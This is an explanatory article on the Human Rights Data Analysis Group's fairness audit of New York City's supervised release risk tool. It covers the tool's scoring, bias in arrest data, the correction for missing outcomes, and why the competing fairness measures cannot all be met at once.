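# The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's Fairness Analysis of New York City's Pretrial Risk Assessment

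## The supervised release tool and how HRDAG rebuilt it

From 2016 until late 2019, New York City used a points-based risk assessment to screen arrested people for supervised release, a programme that let them wait for trial at home under supervision. The tool predicted whether a person would be arrested again for a felony while the first case was still open. In October 2019, Lum and Shah, researchers at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), published an outside audit of the tool, *Measures of Fairness for New York City's Supervised Release Risk Assessment Tool*. They rebuilt the model from its original data and code and tested it against several definitions of racial fairness.

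Defendants enter the programme in the first day or so of a criminal case. After an arrest, the police either give the person a ticket to appear in court later or hold them for arraignment, a hearing at which a judge reads out the charges. If the case does not end there, the judge decides where the defendant will wait for trial. Before 2016, a New York judge had three main options: release without conditions, bail (money the defendant puts up as a guarantee of returning) or detention without bail. *Pursuing Pretrial Justice Through an Alternative to Bail* (Skemer, Redcross and Bloom, 2020), an evaluation of the programme for the research organisation MDRC, reports that in 2015 judges released 70 percent of defendants at this hearing without conditions and set bail for 29 percent. Only 11 percent of those with bail set could pay it on the spot, and more than 40 percent never paid and stayed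 in jail until their cases ended.

Supervised release became another option across the city in March 2016. Social workers checked in with participants by phone and in person, reminded them of court dates and offered referrals to services. To qualify, a defendant had to face a misdemeanour or non-violent felony charge, name a contact staff could reach, and score below "high" on the supervised release tool. In most cases a programme worker calculated the score only when a defence lawyer asked for it. Lawyers asked in fewer than a tenth of the cases with eligible charges, mainly when they feared that the judge would set bail. Of the 20,073 cases that staff screened between May 2017 and January 2019, about 17 percent were ineligible because of the score. Judges generally learned only whether a person was eligible.

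The Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice (MOCJ) commissioned the supervised release tool in 2014, and the New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA), a non-profit, built it. CJA interviews nearly all defendants before they see a judge, over 200,000 a year according to its *Key Partners in the Release Assessment Update Process*. CJA also runs a separate tool, the Release Assessment, which calculates how likely people are to return to court (Data Collaborative for Justice, 2025). The two tools are easy to confuse because CJA built both and both use facts from the same interview.

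HRDAG is a non-profit that applies statistics to human rights violations around the world. Its *About Us* page traces its origin to databases that Patrick Ball began creating in 1991. Kristian Lum was HRDAG's lead statistician, and Tarak Shah was a data scientist there. HRDAG's *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* (2023) defines a pretrial risk assessment tool as one that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested for a new crime if released. Outsiders can often study such tools only from their outputs, but CJA gave Lum and Shah the anonymised data behind the model, the code, and an unpublished methodology report that Eoin Healy had written for the agency in 2015.

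### How the tool scored a person

The tool added up points for eight factors.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 16–19: +6; 20–29: +1; 30–39: −3; 40 or over: −4 |
| First arrest | No: +3; Yes: −3 |
| Full-time work, school, training or caregiving | No: +2; Yes: −2 |
| Misdemeanour conviction in the last year | Yes: +2; No: −2 |
| Drug conviction in the last nine years | Yes: +2; No: −2 |
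| Felony conviction in the last nine years | Yes: +1; No: −1 |
| Warrant in the last four years | Yes: +1; No: −1 |
| Another case already open | Yes: +1; No: −1 |

For the misdemeanour row, Lum and Shah describe a nine-year look-back in their text but list one year in their tables. MOCJ's own scoring table, which Skemer and colleagues reprint, also lists one year, so that figure is better supported.

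The tool sorted totals, which run from −16 to +18, into five risk categories. *Actuarial Injustice* (Ciccolini 2018), a Columbia University master's thesis that tested the same tool, lists the cut points between categories and the felony re-arrest rate that CJA found in each category.

| Risk category | Points | Felony re-arrest rate in CJA's data |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −16 to −10 | 3% |
| Medium-low | −9 to −5 | 6% |
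| Medium | −4 to 0 | 9% |
| Medium-high | 1 to 4 | 13% |
| High | 5 to 18 | 17% |

A 25-year-old man would score 5 if he had a prior arrest, no full-time work or school, a misdemeanour conviction within the past year and another open case, but no recent warrants and no felony or drug convictions. His age adds 1 point, the arrest 3, the lack of work or school 2, the misdemeanour 2 and the open case 1. Having no recent warrants subtracts 1, no felony convictions 1 and no drug convictions 2. His score is the lowest in the "high" category, which makes him ineligible for the programme. With a full-time job he would score 1 and qualify, because each yes-or-no factor adds its points for one answer and subtracts them for the other. If he were instead 17, with no other changes, he would score 10.

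In June 2019 MOCJ raised the minimum score for the "high" category from 5 points to 9, a change that would have made the 25-year-old eligible. The 17-year-old would still have scored "high". However, the Center for Court Innovation's *Expanding Supervised Release in New York City* (2022) reports that the city opened the programme to some high-scoring teenagers at the same time. Lum and Shah's findings concern the earlier thresholds.

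### How well it predicted

The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome. For felony re-arrest, it was 6.8 percent among the 47,370 people in CJA's data who were free before trial. As Ciccolini points out, a forecast that none of them would be re-arrested for a felony would be right 93.2 percent of the time. The percentage of correct predictions is therefore a poor measure of how well a tool like this works.

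CJA used a measure called AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a re-arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one. A coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. CJA's figure was 0.671 for felony re-arrest and 0.680 for re-arrest on any charge, so the tool put such pairs in the right order about two times in three. Lum and Shah call this on a par with many other risk assessment tools. Ciccolini, using a common rule of thumb, calls values from 0.6 to 0.7 "poor but fair". She got 0.713 on her own smaller sample of people arraigned in December 2015, but thinks the result was probably better because she followed everyone for two years, longer than most cases last.

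An AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk, not how likely a "high" scorer is to be re-arrested. In the top category, 17 percent of people were re-arrested for a felony. Ciccolini doubts that anyone who hears "high risk" pictures odds that low. CJA's validation also included little on whether the tool worked equally well across racial groups, and HRDAG set out to fill that gap.

### From arrest records to weights

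CJA started with people the police arrested and held in the first half of 2009. It kept one arrest per person and dropped cases that were still unresolved in mid-2011 unless a court had issued a warrant. It then randomly split the data into an analytic sample for fitting the model and a validation sample for checking it.

The model is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. If *p* is the probability of a felony re-arrest, the method finds the weights that best fit

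log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = constant + weight for age group + weight for open case + … + controls.

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so a difference between two weights corresponds to a ratio of odds. In the model fitted to all the data, the weight for ages 16 to 19 is 0.565 and the weight for 40 and over is −0.348. The difference is 0.913, so a teenager's odds of felony re-arrest are about two and a half times those of an otherwise identical person aged 40 or over. CJA made the weights within each factor sum to zero, so "yes" and "no" earn equal and opposite points.

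The control variables affect how the model is fitted but add no points to a person's score. One is the number of days during which the person could have been re-arrested, since a longer case leaves more time for re-arrest. Lum and Shah would have preferred survival analysis, which is designed for outcomes that unfold over time. The other two controls are part of a correction for the missing outcomes of people who stayed in jail, which Lum and Shah judge to have failed.

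To rebuild the tool, Lum and Shah translated CJA's code from SPSS, a commercial statistics package, into the free language R. They fitted the model separately to the analytic sample, the validation sample and the full data. Their weights exactly matched those in CJA's methodology report, which confirmed that they were auditing the right model, but they ran into problems at the next step.

### The compromise points

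Court staff cannot easily add up numbers like 0.277 by hand, so CJA turned the weights into whole numbers. It set any weight that was not statistically significant to zero, divided the others by the smallest significant weight (ignoring its sign), and rounded the results. In the analytic sample, the smallest significant weight is 0.102, for a felony conviction. The weight for a previous arrest is 0.286, and 0.286 / 0.102 = 2.8, which rounds to 3 points.

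Applying the rule to the three fits gives three sets of points. For each yes-or-no factor, the table shows the answer that raises the score, and the opposite answer subtracts the same number of points.

| Factor | Full-data weight | Analytic points | Validation points | Full-data points | Deployed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 16–19 | 0.565 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Age 20–29 | 0.064 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
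| Age 30–39 | −0.281 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −3 |
| Age 40 or over | −0.348 | −3 | −5 | −5 | −4 |
| Previous arrest | 0.277 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| No full-time activity | 0.152 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Misdemeanour conviction | 0.186 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Drug conviction | 0.167 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Felony conviction | 0.093 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warrant | 0.123 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Open case | 0.126 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

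The deployed column matches none of the other three. CJA called it a "compromise Risk Point system" but did not fully explain how the compromise was reached, so Lum and Shah could only guess. Most of the values are those of the validation sample, but the point for ages 20 to 29 seems to come from the full data, and the −4 for people over 40 looks like the average of −3 and −5. They object that model-builders would normally derive points from the analytic sample, check them on the validation sample and, if they held up, apply the same procedure to all the data. Picking values from different fits risks giving some people scores that their measured risk does not justify.

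HRDAG also compared how the two sets of points affected different groups, subtracting each defendant's score under the full-data points from their score under the hand-picked points in the deployed tool. It found that, at the median, the hand-picked points were relatively most favorable to young, Black and male defendants.

That finding is weaker than it looks, because the two sets of points are in different units. The following calculation is this reference's own and uses only Lum and Shah's published weights. In the full data, the weight for ages 20 to 29 is just significant, and as the smallest significant weight it sets the divisor at 0.064. In the analytic and validation samples that weight is not significant, and the divisors are 0.102 and 0.085. A smaller divisor stretches the scale, so full-data scores run from −22 to 26, while the deployed tool's run from −16 to 18. The 17-year-old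 in the example scores 14 on the full-data scale and 10 on the deployed one, an apparent gain of 4 points. A 45-year-old with a job, a first arrest and a clean record goes from −22 to −16, an apparent loss of 6 points, despite having the lowest possible score on both scales. Any group that scores high will seem to benefit from the shorter scale. Young people score high by construction, and Black defendants scored high on average in CJA's data.

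Scale may account for almost all of the difference. Dividing the full-data weights by 0.093, the felony conviction weight, instead of 0.064 makes every row round to the deployed value, as does any divisor between about 0.087 and 0.099. The deployed points are therefore what a single model fitted to all the data would give in a slightly coarser unit, so hand-picking could have done little to favour anybody. This does not show how CJA chose the points, since a sensible average of the two smaller fits would give much the same ones. Lum and Shah say they cannot tell whether a different set of points would have moved people between risk categories, because CJA did not fully document how it chose the cut points.

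### What MOCJ decided

Much of the tool came from people's decisions rather than from a regression. MOCJ chose felony re-arrest as the outcome. New York law at the time told judges setting bail to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, but Skemer and colleagues recount that the programme's planners felt they could not supervise defendants without some estimate of the risk of new felony charges. The city therefore had a second tool and did not show its scores to judges. CJA tested several models with different variables but did not make the final choice among them. MOCJ also decided on five risk categories, which, according to Ciccolini, policymakers thought would be easy to interpret. She adds that the developers had voiced reservations about the training data and the design. MOCJ may also have influenced the final points, through an undocumented process.

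Lum and Shah conclude that although such tools are often promoted as "evidence-based", this one was at best "evidence-informed". The match with the full-data weights somewhat weakens their criticism of the points, but their conclusion does not depend on that criticism. The data showed that 17 percent of the top category had a felony re-arrest, but MOCJ had to decide whether that justified excluding the whole category from the programme.

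## Checking whether arrest records are a fair measure of crime

Most tests of a risk tool's fairness compare its predictions with what happened afterwards. The supervised release tool predicted felony re-arrest, which was used as a proxy for serious crime because nobody has a record of every crime. But re-arrest depends on what the police do as well as what the defendant does. If the police are more likely to catch a Black offender than a White one, a tool can match the arrest records equally well for both groups and still overstate the risk that Black people pose. Lum and Shah therefore examined the arrest data before calculating any measure of fairness.

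### A perfect forecast of arrests

They illustrate the problem with a hypothetical. Half of Black defendants and half of White defendants commit a serious crime while awaiting trial. The police arrest every Black reoffender but only half of the White ones, and a tool predicts those arrests without a single mistake. With 100 people in each group, the numbers look like this:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
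|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 50 |
| Re-arrested | 50 | 25 |
| Rated risky by the tool | 50 | 25 |
| Reoffend despite a "safe" rating | 0 | 25 |

The tool predicts arrests correctly for every defendant in both groups, so comparing its accuracy across groups reveals no problem. Yet it rates Black defendants risky twice as often as White defendants who behave the same way. Comparing false alarms reveals no problem either, because the police arrest everyone the tool rates risky. The errors appear only when one compares the ratings with the crimes themselves. Of the 75 White defendants rated safe, 25 reoffend, while none of the 50 Black defendants rated safe do.

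Real tools are far from perfect, and a real bias in arrests might be smaller. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) worked out how hidden offending could affect an actual audit. Their main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica had found that among people with no re-arrest, COMPAS rated Black defendants high-risk more often than White defendants. Among people with a re-arrest, it rated White defendants low-risk more often. A common reply was that these gaps merely reflect a higher re-arrest rate among Black defendants.

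Fogliato and colleagues supposed instead that both groups reoffended equally often, and that 12 percent of White defendants had reoffended without getting caught. The true error rates then depend on how COMPAS had rated these hidden reoffenders. In the arrest data, 23 percent of White defendants who were not re-arrested had a high-risk rating, and 48 percent of those who were re-arrested had a low-risk one. The racial gap in the first rate would narrow only if fewer than 23 percent of the hidden reoffenders had high-risk ratings, and the gap in the second only if more than 52 percent did. These conditions cannot both hold, so equal offending would not shrink both gaps, and under most assumptions about the hidden reoffenders the disparities grow. The calculation assumes that the police arrested nobody falsely and missed no Black reoffenders, which the researchers call implausible simplifications.

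### Stop-and-frisk in the training data

CJA's data are from 2009 to 2011, when stop-and-frisk was at its peak. Under this practice, New York police stopped, questioned and sometimes searched people on the street. A federal court later found in *Floyd v. City of New York* that the police had applied it in a racially discriminatory way. Lum and Shah cite a New York Civil Liberties Union count in which 87 percent of the stops in those years were of Black and Latino people.

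The data do not identify which arrests began with a stop, and they contain no detailed charges for re-arrests. Lum and Shah therefore looked at the charges in the original arrests and assumed that re-arrests had a similar mix. They compared these charges with a state Attorney General's report on arrests from stop-and-frisk.

| Charge | Share of stop-and-frisk arrests | Share of all arrests in CJA's data | Share of felony arrests in CJA's data |
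|---|---|---|---|
| Any drug crime | 24% | 29% | 30% |
| Marijuana possession (part of the above) | 15% | 11% | 1% |
| Weapons | 12% | 5% | 9% |
| Trespassing | 14% | 6% | 0% |

If re-arrests followed this pattern, drugs and weapons possession made up nearly four in ten of the felony re-arrests that the tool was trained to predict. But the link to stop-and-frisk is weaker than one might infer from that figure. Lum and Shah point out that counting only felonies excludes trespassing, but it also excludes nearly all marijuana possession. Other drug charges accounted for only about 9 percent of stop-and-frisk arrests. The link is more direct for weapons possession, which was a stated target of the policy.

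For each racial or ethnic group in each borough, Lum and Shah then divided the number of felony arrests by the number of residents. The table gives arrests per 1,000 residents.

| Borough | Drugs: White | Drugs: Black | Drugs: Hispanic | Weapons: White | Weapons: Black | Weapons: Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooklyn | 0.30 | 1.62 | 1.21 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Manhattan | 0.29 | 4.51 | 2.26 | 0.09 | 1.43 | 0.64 |
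| Queens | 0.38 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Staten Island | 0.63 | 2.26 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bronx | 0.98 | 2.67 | 2.11 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

In Manhattan, the Black arrest rate for drug felonies is more than 15 times the White rate, while in the Bronx it is less than three times. Some of that variation may arise because the data record where the police made an arrest, not where the person lived. Lum and Shah had to assume that most of these arrests happened close to home, but Manhattan attracts many people from other boroughs, which could inflate its rates. Counting people in their home boroughs would not close the citywide gap, because the lowest Black rate for drug felonies (1.12, in Queens) is above the highest White rate (0.98, in the Bronx), and for weapons the lowest Black rate is seven times the highest White rate.

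The rates may differ because of biased enforcement, but Lum and Shah acknowledge that Black and Hispanic residents may also have taken part in drug activity or carried illegal weapons more often. Arrest data alone cannot separate these explanations. For drugs, some outside evidence points to bias. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences.

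For violent crime, however, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) found that police generally arrested White offenders at higher rates than Black offenders in assault and robbery cases, and at similar rates in murder and rape cases. Most of the difference came from low arrest rates in places where a larger share of offenders were Black. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into less serious violence against Black victims, or that Black communities with a history of over-policing may cooperate less. The study covered about 3.5 million incidents, each with one victim and one offender, that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. New York was not among those states, and the data omit crimes that nobody reported.

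In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) use COMPAS data to argue that a fairness correction may appear to reduce accuracy only because re-arrest is a biased measure of crime. That reasoning is sound where arrests overstate Black offending. But they also write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, which is too strong for violent crime. Fogliato and colleagues note in their study of violent incidents that the racial make-up of offenders in victims' reports roughly matches that of the people arrested.

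Felony re-arrest in New York combines all of these offences. It probably overstates Black offending for drugs and could understate it for assault and robbery. Lum and Shah's conclusion that the data likely encode racial bias is therefore reasonable. But nobody can calculate the size of the bias from their figures, and even its overall direction depends partly on the mix of re-arrest charges, which they could not see. They suggest training and testing on data from a more recent period, or on types of arrest that leave the police less discretion.

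### People without an outcome

A second problem is that many people in the data have no outcome. A person in jail cannot be rearrested, so only 47,370 of the 92,004 defendants could be used to fit the model or check its predictions. Lum and Shah describe the rest as people who were not released. Many of them may have had no pretrial period, since about a quarter of the city's arraignments between late 2008 and late 2013 ended the case.

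The gap in the data would distort a racial comparison if judges applied different standards to Black and White defendants. For example, if judges jailed Black defendants at risk levels where they released White defendants, the Black defendants they did release would have been selected more strictly for low risk. Their re-arrest rate would then make Black defendants as a whole look safer than they were.

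CJA recognised the problem and tried to solve it with a Heckman correction, named after the economist James Heckman. The standard version has two steps. The analyst first estimates each person's probability of being in the sample, written Φ(*z*), where *z* is a score based on the person's characteristics and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The analyst then calculates the inverse Mills ratio,

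φ(*z*) / Φ(*z*),

where φ is the height of the normal curve at *z*, and adds it to the outcome model as an extra variable. The ratio is large for people who were unlikely to be in the sample. It adjusts for unrecorded traits, such as something a judge noticed in court, that affect both a person's release and their chance of re-arrest.

CJA's version had three faults. The method is not valid for logistic regressions like CJA's, although criminologists often apply it to them. CJA also put estimated probabilities directly into the model instead of the inverse Mills ratio. Finally, Lum and Shah understood CJA's documentation to mean that it added the probability of release to the probability that the case would continue past arraignment to get the overall chance of being in the sample. The sums ran from about 0.3 to 2, but no probability can exceed 1. The two probabilities should be multiplied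 instead. If a case has a 0.9 chance of continuing and the defendant then has a 0.8 chance of release, the combined chance is 0.72, not 1.7. Lum and Shah acknowledge that CJA may have intended two separate corrections, which would remove the objection to the sum but not the other two objections.

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group did not estimate how much the missing outcomes affected its results. A later study of New York bail cases, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022), helps to fill that gap. The city's judges rotate through arraignment shifts, so defendants are assigned to them nearly at random, and some judges release many more people than others. If one judge released everybody, that judge's cases would show how all defendants behave when free, including those whom other judges would jail. No such judge exists, so the economists plotted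 each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100 percent. They counted either a missed court date or any new arrest as misconduct.

Their results confirm that judges applied different standards. Judges released White defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants, and the gap was 4.2 points among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. But the missing outcomes had little effect on audits of algorithms. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), the same economists trained a model on the city's data. It recommended release 7.9 points less often for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same misconduct potential. Using only released defendants, as Lum and Shah had to, made the measured gap 1.2 points smaller.

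The team found a similar result with a simpler model in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024). The model's risk scores were 2.5 points higher for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same misconduct potential. Correcting for the missing outcomes reduced its mean squared error by about 12.5 percent but left the racial gap almost unchanged.

These studies cover the same city and an overlapping period, so they are good evidence that missing outcomes did not drive Lum and Shah's racial comparisons, though not conclusive, because the models and the outcome differ from CJA's. They also do not correct for biased arrests. In the hypothetical with the perfect tool, this method would find no discrimination, because it would compare people with the same potential for arrest rather than people who had behaved the same way. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that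 differences in measured misconduct could come from the over-policing of Black neighbourhoods.

### Arrests as inputs

Arrest records also supply much of the information that goes into a score. In the supervised release tool, a previous arrest changes a person's total by six points, whether or not the earlier case ended in a conviction.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) explains how policing distorts arrest records. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime was more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on crime, adding it to the model improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of crime, because it raises the score of the person who offends less. A model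 can therefore have a higher AUC for re-arrest and still be a worse measure of danger. New York's tool avoided this error by leaving neighbourhood out, but it still treated equal arrest records as equal evidence of crime, regardless of how heavily each person's neighbourhood was policed.

In San Francisco, HRDAG tested another input, the charges that police choose at booking. Lum, Boudin and Price (2020) studied the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the foundation Arnold Ventures developed and more than 40 jurisdictions had adopted, in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*. Chesa Boudin, a former public defender in the city, had just become its District Attorney. The officer who brings a person to jail chooses the booking charges, with almost no oversight. Prosecutors take about 48 hours to decide which charges to file, but the PSA has to be ready within 24,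 so it relies on the charges the officer chose.

During the study period, from mid-2016 to mid-2017, San Francisco used the PSA in four steps:

1. The tool scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, using age, pending charges and past record. It also adds a flag if the risk of a violent arrest is high. Only the flag depends on the current charge.
2. Certain serious charges, such as murder, robbery or felony domestic violence, lead straight to "release not recommended". So does a violent charge combined with the flag, or extradition. This is an exclusion.
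3. For everyone else, a grid converts the two scores into one of four recommendations: release without active supervision, minimum supervision, closer supervision with visits in person, or "release not recommended".
4. Some moderately serious charges raise the recommendation by one level, as does the flag when the current charge is not violent. This is a bump-up.

The second, third and fourth steps were local policy. *Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in San Francisco* (Skog and Lacoe, 2021) reports that the courts, the Sheriff, the District Attorney and other local agencies developed the framework that turns scores into recommendations, including the overrides for certain charges. Much of what Lum and colleagues found therefore concerns San Francisco's rules more than the PSA's scores.

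The researchers matched 1,916 PSA records from the Public Defender's Office to court files and wrote code that reproduced the final recommendation in 97.4 percent of them. For each resolved case (about 88 percent of the total), they ran the code once with all the booking charges and once with only the charges that led to a conviction. The table gives the share of cases in which the booking charges produced a harsher result.

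| Result of charges without a conviction | All | Black | Non-Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 20.9% | 24.5% | 18.1% |
| Bump-up | 17.0% | 16.9% | 17.0% |
| Violence flag | 10.9% | 14.5% | 8.2% |
| Stricter final recommendation | 27.4% | 27.2% | 27.5% |

Black defendants had more unwarranted exclusions, but because more of them started near the top of the scale, their final recommendations did not rise more often. An exclusion has no effect on the recommendation if the grid already gives "release not recommended". It also has no effect if the grid gives the level just below and the person is convicted of a lesser charge that causes a bump-up, since the bump-up alone leads to "release not recommended". The equal figures in the last row therefore depend on harsher starting points for Black defendants. Lum and colleagues warn that if a county made its grid more lenient, a racial gap could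 appear in the final recommendations. They also note that judges see the exclusions and flags on the form and may react to them whatever the final recommendation is.

Conviction is an imperfect measure of whether a charge was justified. Some people are acquitted of charges they are guilty of, and prosecutors drop well-founded charges in plea deals. The researchers also left out convictions in other cases that were part of the same deal, which could exaggerate the effect of overbooking. When they removed the cases where this happened, the figures were lower but the pattern was the same. Other errors could hide overbooking. A high booking charge can become the starting point for plea negotiations, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty, so an inflated charge can itself help lead to a conviction. HRDAG's announcement of the study describes people whose charges did not lead to conviction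 as "overbooked", but the lack of a conviction does not prove that they were.

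## Comparing the fairness measures and their tradeoffs

Most fairness measures treat re-arrest as the true outcome, so any bias in the arrest data carries over into them. Lum and Shah compared the tool's ratings with the re-arrests of the 47,370 people in CJA's data who were free before trial. They used four measures that compare racial groups, and the tool passed only one. The table gives the results for two of the four, AUC and the false positive rate.

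| Measure | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| False positive rate, counting only "high" | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| False positive rate, counting "medium-high" and "high" | 11% | 22% | 17% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one between the White and Black AUCs.

### Results by racial group

Predictive parity requires equal re-arrest rates across racial groups within each risk category, so that a label such as "medium" means the same for everyone. The tool failed this test because White defendants had lower felony re-arrest rates than Black and Hispanic defendants in every category but the lowest.

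Part of that gap could come from the width of the categories, since "High" covers scores from 5 to 18. If the Black defendants in that category have higher scores on average than the White defendants, they will have a higher re-arrest rate even if each score carries the same risk for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls equal risk at every score "calibration" and notes that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Lum and Shah did not report re-arrest rates for individual scores. But race was a statistically significant predictor when they added it to CJA's regression, which suggests that some racial difference remained among people with the same answers on all eight factors.

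Accuracy equity requires equal AUC across racial groups. Lum and Shah judge that the tool roughly met it, since the three values are close. But this is a weak test, because each AUC measures only how well the tool ranks people against others of the same race. If CJA had added 10 points to every Black defendant's score, the ranking among Black defendants and their AUC would stay the same, but far more of them would fall in the "high" category.

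The false positive rate is the share of people without a felony re-arrest whom the tool had classed as high risk. Lum and Shah calculated it twice. The first calculation counted only "high" ratings, the only ones that barred people from supervised release. The second added "medium-high" ratings, which also sound like a prediction of re-arrest. Under both definitions, the rate for Black defendants was about twice the rate for White defendants, and the rate for Hispanic defendants was about one and a half times the White rate. The Black-White ratio is more certain under the broader definition because the published rates are rounded to whole percentages. Rates of 22% and 11% must give a ratio close to 2, while the narrower definition's 7% and 3% could give a ratio anywhere from 1.9 to 3.

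Demographic parity requires the same share of each racial group to fall in each risk category, regardless of later outcomes. It needs no re-arrest data, so the researchers could include all 92,004 defendants. Just over 40 percent of White defendants were in the lowest risk category, compared with about 22 percent of Black defendants. Eleven percent of Black defendants and about 5 percent of White defendants were rated "high" risk. CJA's 2015 methodology report contained the same figures, so the agency knew of this disparity before the programme opened citywide.

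For a tool like this one, failing demographic parity is nearly the same as failing the false positive test. More than nine in ten released defendants had no felony re-arrest, so the share of that group rated "high" cannot differ much from the share of all released defendants rated "high".

The programme's rules on charges added to the racial gap in eligibility. Defendants charged with a violent felony were ineligible whatever their score, and 7.3 percent of White defendants faced such a charge at arraignment, compared with 12.7 percent of Black and 10.6 percent of Hispanic defendants. If violent charges were spread evenly across the scores, the charge and score rules together would exclude about 12 percent of White defendants and 22 percent of Black defendants. Among people with violent felony charges whom judges released anyway, 8.8 percent had a felony re-arrest, close to the rate in the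 tool's "medium" category. Judges probably released the lower-risk ones, so the rate for everyone with such a charge may be higher. Excluding these cases from the analysis did not substantially change the other results.

### Tests of procedure

Some definitions of fairness concern how a tool works rather than how its results differ by race. The simplest, "fairness through unawareness", requires only that the model not use race. The supervised release tool met this definition, but Lum and Shah point out that researchers now mostly cite it as a straw man. A model that excludes race can still use information that differs between racial groups, such as arrest records.

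Another definition requires the same cut-off for everyone. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) derive it by weighing the costs and benefits of detention. They assign each detention a fixed cost, expressed as a fraction *c* of the benefit of preventing one violent crime. Detention is then worthwhile exactly when the person's probability of committing a violent crime is at least *c*, whatever their race. Equalising detention rates or false positive rates would generally require different cut-offs by race. Some lower-risk people in one group would be detained while higher-risk people in another were released, and the same number of detentions would prevent less crime.

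The tool used the same cut-offs for all races, so it formally met this definition. But according to CJA's methodology report, the agency chose the cut-offs that gave the best AUC rather than those that best balanced costs and benefits. Lum and Shah conclude that the tool was therefore not consistent with the reasoning behind the definition. That reasoning also depends on accurate estimates of each person's risk. If race still predicts re-arrest among people with the same score, the same cut-off score corresponds to different levels of risk for different races.

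The last procedure, from Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor, aims to stop other factors from standing in for race. If Black defendants have both more drug convictions and more re-arrests, for example, a model without race may give drug convictions too much weight. The analyst includes race when fitting the model, then predicts each person's risk as if they belonged to each racial group in turn and averages the results. When Lum and Shah tried this, the new predictions were highly correlated with the old ones, and the racial make-up of the high-risk group did not change substantially when its size was held constant. The disparity therefore came mainly from differences in the factors themselves, such as age and criminal record, rather than from weights that had absorbed the effect of race. This procedure cannot correct a factor that the police have already distorted.

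### Why the measures conflict

The conflict between fairness measures became widely known through COMPAS, a risk tool used in Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examined 7,214 defendants there. Among those with no new offence on record within two years, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of White defendants had a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its tool met predictive parity and accuracy equity. ProPublica's own tables support the claim of predictive parity fairly well, since 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of White defendants with medium or high scores reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later identified a processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent but had little effect on the false positive rates.

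Both sides had described the same tool correctly. Chouldechova explained how that was possible with an equation that links the measures:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

- FPR is the false positive rate.
- *p* is the group's base rate, the share of its members with a re-arrest.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high who have a re-arrest.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people with a re-arrest whom the tool had rated high.

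The equation follows from counting people. The tool correctly rates a share *p* × TPR of any group as high risk. For each of these correct ratings there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false alarms, or almost five when PPV is 17 percent. Multiplying the two gives the false alarms as a share of the group, and dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share of people without a re-arrest, gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

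In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 10,000 people, with base rates of 5 percent and 8 percent, and a tool has a PPV of 17 percent and a TPR of 15 percent in both. In group A, 500 people are re-arrested, and the tool rates 75 of them high. Those 75 are 17 percent of everyone rated high, so there are also about 366 false alarms among the 9,500 people who are not re-arrested, or 3.9 percent. In group B, the tool rates 120 of the 800 re-arrested people high, and the same PPV implies about 586 false alarms among the other 9,200 people, or 6.4 percent.

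A designer who gives group B the same false positive rate as group A has to give up equality on another fairness measure. The table shows the options.

| Group and design | PPV | TPR | FPR | Share rated high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 15% | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| B, with A's PPV and TPR | 17% | 15% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| B, with A's PPV and FPR | 17% | 9% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| B, with A's TPR and FPR | 25% | 15% | 3.9% | 4.7% |

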